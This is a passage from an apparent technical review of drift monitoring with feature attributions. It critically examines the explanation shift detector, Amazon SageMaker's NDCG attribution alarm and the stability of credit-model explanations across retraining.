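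The pandemic would break the condition in another way. If every outcome probability stays within ε, the overall admission rate can't change by more than ε. A rise of ten percentage points therefore means that ε is at least 0.10, and the guarantee allows an error of at least 0.20, which is too large to be useful. Part of the problem is that the matching has to include all the earlier patients, even those with cut fingers who no longer come, so it pairs some of them with people who arrive by ambulance and predicts that the hospital will send those people home.

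Decker and colleagues tested XPE on image datasets with eight kinds of artificial damage, such as fog, specks and changes in brightness. They measured how well the blame assigned to parts of an image correlated with the actual change in error when they restored those parts. XPE's average correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 across the 32 combinations of dataset and damage. They also tested a simple comparison of ordinary attributions before and after the shift, which is close to what the Southampton team tracked. The correlation for this method was 0.12 or less in 26 of the 32 combinations.

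This is evidence against assuming that the input whose attribution changed most is the one that harmed performance. It comes from the developers of a rival method, and from images rather than patient records, but the gap is large. The developers also note that it is still unclear when a change in attributions reliably indicates a drop in performance.

XPE did much worse on tabular data, which the hospital models use. The researchers took four datasets and two models for each, deleted a quarter of the values in one column, and filled the gaps with the column's average. The correlation between the change in error that XPE attributed to the damaged column and the actual change in error was 0.12 or lower in seven of the eight cases, and 0.43 in the other. For a variant that uses the change in the model's uncertainty instead of borrowed outcomes, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.42. XPE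 still beat the comparison of attributions in all eight cases, and the paper presents this as a success. But at a correlation of 0.05, an engineer would have little reason to start with the column that XPE singled out.

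## The explanation shift detector and the census experiments

The Southampton team plotted the average attribution of each input but had no rule for how large a change should count. Mougan and colleagues compare whole sets of attributions and reduce the comparison to a single number, which could serve as an alarm. Their method needs no outcomes. According to *Unsupervised Model Monitoring through Explanation Shift*, a summary from one author's institution, the University of Stuttgart, the motive was that monitors of inputs and monitors of predictions both raise too many false alarms and miss too many real changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), the first author's thesis, focuses on the time between a model making its predictions and anybody acting on them.

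### How the detector works

Suppose a bank has trained a model on past applicants to predict loan defaults, and has held back some applicants from the same period. An analyst computes Shapley values for the held-back applicants and for this month's applicants, which gives each applicant a row of attributions, one per input. She labels the old rows 0 and the new rows 1, then trains a second classifier, usually a logistic regression, to predict the label from the attributions. The old rows should come from held-back applicants because a model can fit its training cases too closely, which might make their attributions different from those of other applicants.

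She trains the classifier on half of the rows and tests it on the other half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two groups, so the bank has no evidence of an attribution shift.

The AUROC will rarely be exactly 0.5, even when nothing has changed. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new rows in the test half, the standard error is about 0.013, so an AUROC of 0.52 means little. With 50,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.002, so 0.505 would be statistically significant but would hardly justify a review. Mougan and colleagues don't propose a threshold for action. A bank could run the detector on many random splits of its old applicants to see how much the AUROC varies by chance, but it would still have to decide how large a shift matters.

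The threshold would also apply to only one pairing of model and detector. The team tried 42 pairings on the same shift in US income data, and the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625. Very simple decision trees hardly responded to the shift, while more complex models did.

If the AUROC is high, the classifier's coefficients show which attributions separate the old rows from the new. For example, a large positive coefficient for credit history means that a higher credit history attribution makes the classifier more likely to label a row as new. The coefficients need careful interpretation because their size also depends on how widely each attribution varies, and two correlated attributions can split the weight.

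### Predictions and attributions

A changed prediction always implies a changed attribution. Because attributions are additive, two applicants with different predictions must have attributions with different sums, so at least one attribution must differ.

An applicant's prediction equals the average prediction plus the sum of her attributions. Two groups with the same distribution of attribution rows must therefore have the same distribution of predictions, so a shift in predictions always comes with a shift in attributions.

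The converse is false. A counterexample is the model f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ is uniform between 1 and 2 in the old data, and the two ranges are swapped in the new data. The predictions have the same distribution in both datasets because the order of addition makes no difference. That distribution is triangular on 1 to 3, with density s − 1 for a sum s between 1 and 2, and 3 − s between 2 and 3. The published paper wrongly describes it as uniform on 1 to 3, and the preprint by Mougan and colleagues wrongly describes it as uniform on 0 to 3. These errors don't affect the argument, which depends only on the old and new distributions being the same.

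The old averages are 0.5 and 1.5, so the attributions are φ₁ = x₁ − 0.5 and φ₂ = x₂ − 1.5. In the old data, both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the new data, φ₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and φ₂ between −1.5 and −0.5. The old and new attributions don't overlap, so the detector's AUROC would be 1, while a monitor of predictions would not detect the shift. But a monitor of inputs would detect it immediately, because x₁ is now entirely outside its old range.

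Both results require the analyst to keep the reference data fixed. If her software took the averages from the new data, φ₁ would become x₁ − 1.5, which again lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the shift would vanish. Mougan and colleagues make this mistake in an appendix. They subtract new averages from new data in a linear model and conclude that the attributions have shifted, although that subtraction makes the two distributions identical.

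They also ran the swap as an experiment and report that the predictions did not differ. They describe the models in this set of experiments as boosted trees, which cannot extrapolate. A tree trained only on values of x₁ below 1 and x₂ above 1 would treat both as roughly 1 after the swap. It would predict about 2 for nearly every new case, and a test on 50,000 cases would easily detect the difference. The reported result fits a linear model better.

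### Correlated inputs and unused inputs

For a more realistic test, the team drew 50,000 cases with two independent standard normal inputs and another 50,000 in which the inputs had a correlation of 0.2. They trained boosted trees to predict the product of the two inputs. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, as expected, because neither input's own distribution had changed. The same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

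The reason is easy to work out for a model that has learned the product exactly. Both inputs average zero, so the expected product is still zero when only one of them is known, and each input receives half of the final value, x₁x₂/2. Independent inputs have the same sign half of the time, but at a correlation of 0.2 this rises to about 56 per cent, and the average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. Because each attribution is exactly half of the prediction, a test on the predictions would have found this shift just as well.

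Another experiment added a third input unrelated to the outcome, then raised it by one standard deviation. The input test detected a change, and the tests on predictions and attributions did not. This confirms that attributions can filter out irrelevant drift, but predictions did so too.

Mougan and colleagues then compared their detector with seven other methods. In one experiment, they raised the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 1. In the other, they trained income models on white Americans and mixed in a growing share of people from a racial group absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each method's output and the size of the shift. A method scores 1 if its output rises linearly with the shift.

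| Method | Rising correlation | Unseen group, logistic regression model | Unseen group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
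| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Ranking of inputs by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on attributions (the detector) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The detector does well in every column, which supports the claim that it handles different kinds of shift, but its lead over the best simple alternative is small. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount predictions would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. It takes much less computation than thousands of Shapley values, and the team acknowledge that it came close behind the detector in both experiments. They also claim that the detector beat the best alternative on the unseen group, but in their own figures the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on inputs matched the detector or did marginally better.

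The classifier on inputs may have scored low because of the type of model used. A logistic regression can only form weighted sums of the inputs, and a change in correlation does not change the average of any such sum. If the team used logistic regression here as well, the classifier could not have detected the shift, whereas a tree-based classifier could have. The scoring also favours a steady response over an early one. A method that jumped to near certainty at a correlation of 0.1 would score worse than one that rose slowly, although a bank might well prefer the earlier response.

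### California, Kansas and Puerto Rico

The census experiments use the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on Californians surveyed in 2014 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They ran the detector separately on 2018 data from California, Hawaii, Kansas, Minnesota, New York, Puerto Rico and Texas. California in 2018 was closest to the held-back Californians of 2014, and Puerto Rico was furthest. In a version with linear models, the detector's AUROC for Puerto Rico was 0.736.

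To find the inputs responsible, the team refitted the detector on 1,000 random resamples and measured how far each coefficient had moved from its values for California in 2014. For Puerto Rico, the coefficient for place of birth moved the most, by 0.81, compared with 0.014 for California in 2018. This is unsurprising, since most people in Puerto Rico were born there and few Californians were, and a simple table of birthplaces would have shown the difference. The detector also shows that the income model relies on place of birth, which a lender might want to discuss with its lawyers before considering drift.

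The order of the places is less certain than it seems. In the preprint, Mougan and colleagues reported the largest shift on the income task for Kansas and cited place of birth and working hours as reasons. In the published appendix, the same passage describes a different task, predicting long commutes, but neither input appears in the chart for that task. Puerto Rico stands out more clearly in two other tasks, predicting who has a job and who has recently moved house, where citizenship was among the main reasons.

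More seriously, the team do not report how well the income model predicted incomes in Puerto Rico. The survey records incomes, so they could have compared the detector's AUROC with the model's loss of accuracy for seven places and four tasks. Those 28 points would have shown whether a high AUROC is a reason to worry about a model's errors. As it stands, the experiment shows that the detector responds when a model moves to a different population. That is closer to a bank opening in a new country than to drift among its existing customers, and the detector responded little to the four years that passed in California.

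The detector may have missed a problem in California, where it found little sign of change. Wages rose between 2014 and 2018, so a Californian of a given age, occupation and education was probably more likely to earn over $50,000 at the end than at the start. This would be concept drift, which the team acknowledge their method cannot detect without outcomes. They also do not claim that it can predict a loss of performance. Mougan and colleagues had been more optimistic in a 2022 workshop paper, where they called attribution shift a more suitable indicator of declining performance than shifts in inputs or predictions.

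The published paper includes a concept drift experiment in which the outcome changes from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂² while the input distribution stays the same. The attributions differ clearly, but only because the team trained a second model on the new outcomes and compared its attributions with those of the first. A bank that already had those outcomes could measure the old model's errors directly.

### How the definition of a Shapley value affects the alarm

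Mougan and colleagues introduce the correlated-inputs result with a linear model, f = γ + ax₁ + bx₂. For this model, the result holds under only one definition of the Shapley value. Calculating a Shapley value requires the expected prediction when only some inputs are known, so the analyst must make an assumption about the others. For an interventional value, she draws the unknown inputs from the reference data regardless of the known ones. For an observational value, she draws them from cases that match the known ones, so a high income is paired with the savings and debts typical of people with high incomes.

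Under the interventional definition, the attribution of x₁ in the linear model is

φ₁ = a(x₁ − μ₁)

where μ₁ is the average of x₁ in the reference data. It depends on x₁ alone. If the correlation between the inputs changes but x₁ keeps its own distribution, φ₁ keeps its distribution too, and the single-attribution tests that gave tiny p-values for the product would find nothing. The product model worked because it contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the other.

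The linear model's predictions do change. With a and b equal to 1 and standard deviations of 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 raises their variance from 2 to 2.4. The attributions also change, as the proof above requires, because φ₁ and φ₂ become correlated. But the average of each stays the same, so a logistic regression would still have an AUROC of about 0.5, and the detector would miss a shift that a test on predictions could find.

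The published derivation avoids this by using observational values. For a = b = 1 and equal standard deviations, with ρ for the correlation, the formula works out as

φ₁ = (x₁ − μ₁) + ½ρ[(x₁ − μ₁) − (x₂ − μ₂)]

If x₁ is one unit above average and x₂ is average, the attributions are 1 and 0 at ρ = 0, and 1.1 and −0.1 at ρ = 0.2. Neither the model nor the case has changed. The distribution of φ₁ widens, as the team say, but only because they put the new data's correlation into the formula. An analyst who kept the old correlation of zero would get 1 and 0 again, and the single-attribution tests would again find nothing.

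Researchers have argued about the two definitions for years. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use causal theory to argue that the interventional version is the right way to leave an input out. They think attempts to "improve" the SHAP software by using the other definition are flawed. The usual objection to the interventional version is that drawing unknown inputs at random creates impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the argument that interventional values can mislead when inputs are highly correlated, and proposes another version that also counts the effect of one input through others. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real datasets to argue that neither definition is right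 in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the matter "a source of controversy".

The interventional definition is easier to defend for an alarm on a frozen model. Suppose a model uses only income, and the price of an applicant's phone has a correlation of 0.6 with income in the reference data. Measured in standard deviations, the observational attribution of phone price is 0.3 times its distance from the average, although the model ignores phone price. If applicants then buy phones that are one standard deviation more expensive while their incomes stay the same, the average attribution of phone price rises to 0.3 and that of income falls to −0.3. The alarm may go off even though no prediction has changed. Avoiding such false alarms was supposed to be the detector's main advantage over input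 monitoring. The unused input in the team's own experiment did not cause this problem because it was independent of the other inputs.

Mougan and colleagues checked whether the definition matters in practice by comparing California in 2014 with Puerto Rico in 2018 on all four census tasks. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.736438 and 0.736439 for income, and they concluded that the differences are negligible. But they used linear models with a linear detector, and the agreement follows from algebra. In a linear model, both kinds of attribution are weighted sums of the inputs' distances from their averages. The detector, a logistic regression, also forms a weighted sum, so it can nearly always reach the same scores from either kind. It could also reach them from the raw inputs, provided the model uses all of them. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about boosted trees, which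 the main census experiments used.

Even when the AUROC is the same, the two definitions can lead to different diagnoses. Suppose income and savings have a correlation of 0.6, a model adds them with equal weight, and new applicants have incomes one standard deviation higher but the same savings. Under the interventional definition, the average attribution of income rises by 1 and that of savings stays at zero. Under the observational definition, the average attribution of income rises by 1.3 and that of savings falls by 0.3. An investigator using the observational values might look for a change in savings that never happened.

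The coefficients in the census comparison also agree to about four decimal places, apart from one reversed sign that is presumably a misprint. The coefficients should have differed for correlated inputs, so the two calculations probably produced nearly the same attributions.

A bank that adopts such an alarm should therefore specify the definition, the software settings and the reference data in its monitoring rule, as well as the threshold. If the definition, settings or reference data change, the analyst should recompute the old attributions before comparing them with the new ones. Otherwise a software update could set off the alarm without any change in the applicants or the model.

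### Other attribution methods

The detector can use LIME instead of Shapley values. Mougan and colleagues repeated one synthetic and one census test with LIME and found that it detected the shifts about as well. LIME was far slower because it fits a separate model for every case. Its explanations also depend on which cases the analyst counts as nearby, and they warn that the resulting instability could cause false alarms or hide a real shift.

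They compared how well the two methods detected the shifts but not which inputs each one singled out. SHAP and LIME could both detect a change but attribute it to different inputs. This may be tolerable if the alarm only prompts an investigation, but it is a bigger problem if the bank sends its data engineers to repair whichever input has the largest coefficient.

The team also cite more general objections to feature attribution: published attacks that fool both LIME and SHAP, and proofs that attribution methods have limits. They accept that using the SHAP software brings in its known drawbacks. In the detector's defence, it needs less from an attribution than a refused applicant does. It needs attributions that add up to the prediction and give nothing to unused inputs, and an explanation that describes one person's refusal badly may still change when the population changes. This defence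 applies to the AUROC but not to the coefficients, which an investigator reads as reasons. Before acting on the coefficients, the bank can replace the suspect input's new values with typical old ones and see how far the predictions move.

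## Amazon's alarm for changes in feature importance

Mougan and colleagues left users of their detector to choose an alarm threshold, but Amazon sells a monitor that comes with one. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, hosts customers' models through SageMaker, whose Model Monitor component checks those models while they are in use. At its launch in December 2019, Model Monitor covered only drift in the data. A year later, Amazon added an alarm for changes in feature attributions. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) presents this alarm as a possible early signal of falling accuracy that does not require outcomes.

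AWS's documentation page for the alarm, *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, still lists the alert threshold as 0.90. According to the page, Model Monitor closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features.

### From live traffic to an alert

Suppose the bank hosts its default model on SageMaker. Each application goes to the model's endpoint, the address where it receives requests, and Model Monitor stores copies of some or all of the applications and predictions. According to AWS's *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, copying stops when disk use is high, so a sudden rush of applicants might leave fewer records than a quiet day.

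The bank then runs a baseline job on a stored set of applicants. The job computes Shapley values for each applicant and averages their absolute values across applicants to get one importance figure per input. A scheduled job repeats the calculation on recent applications and compares the two sets of figures. AWS's *Schedule Feature Attribute Drift Monitoring Jobs* schedules its example job every hour and tells users to leave outcomes out of the data.

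The bank has to make several choices before the alarm can work, including which data to compare with live data. AWS says the alarm compares live data with training data, but the sample code in its *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* uses cases held back from training. Held-back cases are the better choice, as they were for the explanation shift detector.

The bank must also supply the values that stand in for unknown inputs. The sample code uses a single row of column averages, so it explains each prediction by comparing the applicant with an average person, whose values may be impossible for a real applicant, such as 0.4 of a mortgage. It also limits the software to 100 combinations of known and unknown inputs. Four inputs have only 16 combinations, but 30 have over a billion, so the importance figures for a larger model are estimates with some noise.

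If the comparison gives a score below 0.90, the job records a violation. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the record contains the score but has no field for the input that changed. One sample message reads "Feature attribution drift 0.7639720923277322 exceeds threshold 0.9", which could be confusing because the score is actually below the threshold, and a lower score means more drift.

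### How the score works

The score is the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which search engineers use to judge whether a list of results puts the most relevant ones first. Nigenda and colleagues define it as

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

where i is a position in the ranking, fᵢ is the input in that position in the baseline data, f′ᵢ is the input in that position in the live data, and a is an input's importance in the baseline data. Each input therefore keeps its old importance but moves to its new position. The formula divides the first input's importance by 1, the second's by 1.58, the third's by 2 and the fourth's by 2.32, so moving an important input down the list lowers the total. Dividing by iDCG, the total for the original order, makes the score 1 when the order has not changed.

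Suppose the baseline importance is 0.40 for card use, 0.30 for debt payments, 0.20 for income and 0.10 for credit history. Then

iDCG = 0.40/1 + 0.30/1.58 + 0.20/2 + 0.10/2.32 = 0.732

If card use and debt payments swap places, then

DCG = 0.30/1 + 0.40/1.58 + 0.20/2 + 0.10/2.32 = 0.695

and the score is 0.695/0.732, or about 0.95. The table shows this and some other changes.

| Change in the live ranking | NDCG | Alarm at 0.90? |
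|---|---|---|
| Income and credit history swap places | 0.99 | No |
| Card use and debt payments swap places | 0.95 | No |
| Card use falls from first to third | 0.91 | No |
| Card use falls from first to last | 0.89 | Yes |
| Credit history rises from last to first | 0.80 | Yes |
| The whole order reverses | 0.75 | Yes |

The first row shows why Amazon might prefer this score to a simple count of changed positions. In a model with dozens of minor inputs, some will swap positions every week, and these swaps don't warrant an alert.

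In the next two rows, debt payments have replaced card use as the most important input, but the alarm does not go off, even when card use drops to third. This matters to a lender that must tell refused applicants its main reasons. A swap of the top two inputs would trigger the alarm here only if card use led debt payments by slightly more than 0.20 in the baseline. With baseline values of 0.45 and 0.25, the swap still scores just above 0.90.

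Nigenda and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but the lowest possible score in this example is 0.75, which results from a full reversal of the ranking. The swap's score of 0.95 is therefore a fifth of the way from a perfect score to the lowest possible one. That lowest score depends on the baseline values, so a threshold of 0.90 is stricter for some models than for others. Nigenda and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.90.

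### Changes that a ranking leaves out

The live importance figures affect the score only through their order. AWS illustrates the alarm with a hypothetical college admissions model in which the importance of the SAT score falls from 0.70 to 0.10, school grades fall from 0.50 to 0.20, and class rank rises from 0.05 to 0.70. This reverses the order and gives a score of 0.69. The score would be the same if the three live figures were 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34, although the order means little when the figures are so close.

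The score doesn't change if the features stay in the same order, however much their importance changes. If the bank's four figures went from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.85, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, the model would be relying almost entirely on card use, but the score would still be 1. The alarm is also weak when the baseline figures are close together. If they were 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, even a full reversal of the order would score 0.94, so credit history could go from the least important input to 80 per cent of total importance without an alert.

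Averaging absolute values also removes the direction of each attribution. Suppose that in the baseline data, card use adds 4 points to the predicted risk for half the applicants and subtracts 4 points for the other half. Later, only people with high card use apply, and it adds 4 points for all of them. The average absolute value is 4 both times, although card use has raised the average prediction by 4 points. The alarm could also fail to go off if a retrained model treated high income as a sign of higher risk instead of lower risk.

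AWS offers two other ways of averaging. The mean of the squared values also loses the direction of an input's effect. The median keeps it, but the published formula ranks inputs from highest to lowest value, so an input that typically lowers the predicted risk by 4 points would rank below one that has no effect.

Changes within a group of applicants can also disappear in the average. Suppose the order of importance reverses completely for 49 per cent of the bank's applicants, perhaps those who use a new mobile app, and stays the same for everyone else. The overall figures become 0.253, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.247, which are in the same order as before, so the score is 1, the highest possible. If the share rises to 51 per cent, a change affecting one more applicant in fifty, the order of the averages reverses and the score drops to 0.75, the lowest possible.

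A bank can recover some of this information. AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis* explains that the monitoring job also sends the importance of each input to CloudWatch, Amazon's general monitoring service, where customers can chart it and set their own alarms. A rule that the importance of card use must stay within 10 percentage points of its baseline share would catch the rise from 0.40 to 0.85. It would still miss changes of direction, and the bank would have to calculate importance separately for a group to find changes within it.

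### Evidence for an early warning

Nigenda and colleagues cite an incident at Google to support the claim that attributions can give early warning. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly, Sato and Gruia, 2021) describes an alert that Gruia, a software engineer, received in October 2019 about a model that recommended content to billions of people. One input had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. After Gruia retrained the model, two other inputs gained importance in place of the first.

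The incident is good evidence that an attribution alarm can help an engineer find a serious fault, but weaker evidence that the alarm comes early. Accuracy dropped sharply when the input lost importance, and clicks on recommendations can be measured within moments, so a performance monitor might have detected the problem just as quickly. Google's alert also concerned a single input, whereas Amazon's score combines all of them. The fall of card use from first to third shows how that score could miss a similar loss.

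Amazon's own paper tests other parts of the system but not the attribution alarm. In a simulation where the relation between one input and the outcome changed after every 100 cases, retraining whenever the recent error passed a threshold gave a better balance of error and cost than retraining at fixed intervals. This is a reasonable argument for retraining only when needed, but the trigger was the model's actual error, which the attribution alarm is meant to work without measuring. In another test, copying live data raised processor and memory use by less than 1 per cent.

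The attribution alarm needs a test like the third one, in which Nigenda and colleagues used a public dataset on incomes to test an alarm that detects bias, meaning differences in outcomes between groups. They ran the alarm 100 times at each of several sample sizes and counted how often it went off when it should and when it shouldn't. With about 200 cases it was right more than 80 per cent of the time when bias was absent or high, and with about 2,000 it was nearly always right.

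The bias alarm also allows for sampling error by recalculating the measure on random resamples, whereas the documented rule for attributions only compares one score with 0.90. A bank that receives only 30 applications in an hour could therefore get an alert by chance, and it would have to test groups of 30 stored applicants to find out how often this happens.

Lack of testing is common among monitoring products. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and the rest were material such as company blogs and tool documentation. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 (58 per cent) give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled settings, and only nine report an evaluation in live production.

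Some of the 45 are presumably product pages, where few readers would expect an experiment, and a company may run tests that it never publishes. But the reviewers had already excluded approaches that practitioners neither built nor used and that had no evidence of real deployment, so live evaluations are rare even among tools with some connection to practice. The counts cover every kind of monitoring, including checks on data quality and response times, so they do not give a success rate for attribution alarms, but they are a reason for a buyer to ask for one.

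Research on explanations has a similar gap. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review from Lund University, maps 219 peer-reviewed papers from 2020 to 2025 onto the stages of building and running a model. MLOps, or machine learning operations, is the engineering work of keeping models in service. Most papers concern models already in use, especially monitoring by developers and support for people making decisions. Far fewer concern training or checks before release. The review concludes that researchers have not sufficiently validated the reliability of explanation methods.

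The Lund review identifies four uses of explanations in monitoring: to explain silent failures, in which a model gets worse without any error message, and to explain concept drift, data drift and anomalies. These uses overlap, because the last three are among the most common causes of silent failures. All four are mainly forms of diagnosis, in which an explanation helps an engineer find out why something looks wrong. Amazon's alarm instead uses attributions for detection, and its alert omits the name of the input, the detail most useful for diagnosis. The Lund review did not formally assess the quality of the papers, so it is a better guide to what researchers study than to which methods work.

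### The work left to people

Naveed and colleagues find that software now does most of the observing, detecting and reporting, while people still do much of the configuring of monitors, investigating of problems and responding to them. Amazon's alarm fits this description. The bank's staff choose the baseline, the averaging method, the schedule and who receives the alert. When an alert shows a score of 0.76, somebody has to use the charts to find the input that moved and then work out the cause.

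The cause of an alarm may lie outside the part of the system that the monitor covers. Naveed and colleagues report that most monitoring focuses on the model's inputs and outputs at prediction time, and that no source in their review covers a whole production system. Nigenda and colleagues give an example in which another service stops converting a category into the separate columns that the model expects. An alert about the wrong number of columns would help an operator find this fault much more than an NDCG of 0.76 would, and restoring the previous version may be the quickest repair.

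New customers have still more of this work to do because AWS has withdrawn the product. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends a set of open-source templates, which it says support attribution monitoring as well as the other checks. It gives instructions for replacing the monitors for data quality, model quality and bias, but none for replacing the attribution monitor. *Clarify availability change*, which covers the component that calculates the Shapley values, suggests running the SHAP software on a schedule and adding its results to the same system. It specifies neither a score nor a threshold, so the bank would have to choose both.

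The templates do come with default alarms for input drift. One goes off when more than 30 per cent of inputs drift, and another when more than 5 per cent do. For a model with 20 inputs, the first needs at least seven drifting inputs and the second at least two. If the bank tested 20 independent, stable inputs at the 5 per cent level, two or more would fail by chance about a quarter of the time, enough to set off the second alarm.

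## Credit models that keep their accuracy but change their reasons

When a bank retrains its default model, it normally checks that the new version is at least as accurate as the old one. But the new version can rank applicants just as well while relying on different inputs, and monitoring the inputs won't detect this if the applicants have not changed. This is the strongest argument for monitoring attributions separately from accuracy. Attributions also change when a bank retrains on nearly the same data, however, so it needs to know how much change is normal before it treats any of it as a warning.

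### Why equally accurate models can use different inputs

Suppose the bank records each applicant's stated income and the monthly deposits into her account, and the two have a correlation of 0.99. It trains three versions of a simple model, all with an average predicted risk of 5 per cent. Version A lowers the predicted risk by 2 percentage points for each standard deviation of income above the average and raises it by 2 points for each standard deviation below. Version B does the same with deposits, and version C uses both inputs, with 1 point for each.

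One applicant's income is 1.5 standard deviations below average and her deposits are 1.4 below. Her high card use adds 2 points in every version.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +3.0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Deposits | 0 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| Card use | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Predicted risk | 10.0% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Main reason | Income | Deposits | Card use |

If the bank refuses anyone above 9 per cent, it refuses her under all three versions, but the main reason is different in each. Card use comes first in version C only because that version splits her low earnings between two inputs, which together still add 2.9 points.

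An accuracy test can hardly distinguish these versions, because the predictions of A and B typically differ by about 0.3 points. Even if A were exactly right, the bank would need roughly 95,000 applicants with known outcomes before A's advantage reached two standard errors. With less data, which version fits best depends largely on chance, so a few different training cases or a different random seed can change the main reason.

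### How training affects the stability of reasons

Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of a model's weights during training, can make the choice less arbitrary. The penalty on the income and deposit weights is 2², or 4, for versions A and B, but 1² + 1², or 2, for version C, whose fit is nearly the same. Training with weight decay will therefore tend to produce a model close to C every time.

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, give a more general version of this argument for neural networks. They first limit how far a model's parameters θ can move when the bank continues training it on shifted data:

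‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L·d/γ) + c

Here d is the distance between the old and new training data after pairing each old case with a new one, and L measures how sharply the old model responds to small changes in its inputs. γ is the strength of the weight decay, and c is a small constant. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the main term.

They then derive an upper limit on how much the explanations can change. Their explanations are gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. The average change in gradients is at most the change in parameters multiplied by a sensitivity factor. For a network with one hidden layer, this factor grows with the size of the weights and with the curvature of the activation function, the function each unit applies to its input. If a model's response curves sharply, a small change in its parameters can move an applicant to a part of the curve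 with a very different slope.

These are upper limits, and the proof assumes that training has a single best solution, which rarely holds for real networks. The experimental results still follow the same pattern. Meyer and colleagues trained networks on life expectancy data up to 2011, then retrained them from scratch with the later years included. The average change in gradients was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with a decay of 0.01. With a decay of 0.001, switching to a smoother activation function reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.076.

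Part of the first effect may occur because weight decay shrinks all gradients and therefore the differences between them. But agreement on the five most important inputs, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradients, also improved with stronger weight decay and lower curvature.

Their results on credit data show how unstable individual explanations can be. They added slight random noise to training data from a set of 9,871 loan applications with 23 inputs, then retrained from the same random starting point. On average, 64 per cent of an applicant's top three SHAP inputs stayed in the top three with the same sign. Only 19 per cent of applicants kept all three. Some of this instability may come from the version of SHAP they used, which relies on random sampling, so its values can vary even when the model does not.

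Meyer and colleagues recommend continuing to train the old model instead of starting again. Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2024), in *Drifting explanations in continual learning*, seem to find the opposite. They trained image and sequence classifiers in stages, adding new classes at each stage, and compared the classifiers' explanations with those of a model trained on all the data at once. Models with similar accuracy gave different explanations in every experiment. Training only on the newest data often produced explanations far from the comparison model's. Replay, which mixes in stored older examples, generally kept them close, but explanations from fully trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, matched poorly even with replay.

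The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Meyer and colleagues test whether a model's explanations after a small shift stay close to those of its previous version. Cossu and colleagues test whether the explanations after a large shift match those of a model trained on all the data. If a bank continues training last year's model, its explanations may stay close to last year's but differ from those of a model trained on all the bank's loans.

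*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy for image models, which is to train them to keep relying on recognisable features, such as a bird's curved beak. Lenders that use boosted trees cannot assume that any of this will work for their models. The theory of Meyer and colleagues covers only differentiable models, which excludes trees.

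### Three credit studies

The phrase "Explanations Changed, Predictions Did Not", quoted earlier, comes from a pilot study at Auckland University of Technology that is available only as an abstract. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on a well-known credit dataset. They simulated changes in the applicants, in how applicants' characteristics relate to creditworthiness, and in the amount of noise, then retrained the model. They used the same unseen applicants to generate explanations from both versions, so differences between the applicants being explained cannot account for the change in explanations.

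Accuracy stayed about the same, while the most important inputs and their weights changed considerably. The abstract gives no figures, so readers cannot judge how large the change was. Some of the change was desirable, because if the researchers altered what makes an applicant creditworthy, a model that learned the new relation should give different reasons.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (Shivogo, 2025) covers a longer period, using lending data for 2015 to 2024 built to mirror real economic and demographic changes. Shivogo tested a boosted-tree model on each successive year after retraining it on all the earlier years. Its AUROC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. He then averaged the absolute Shapley values for each input and used three measures to compare these averages between consecutive years.

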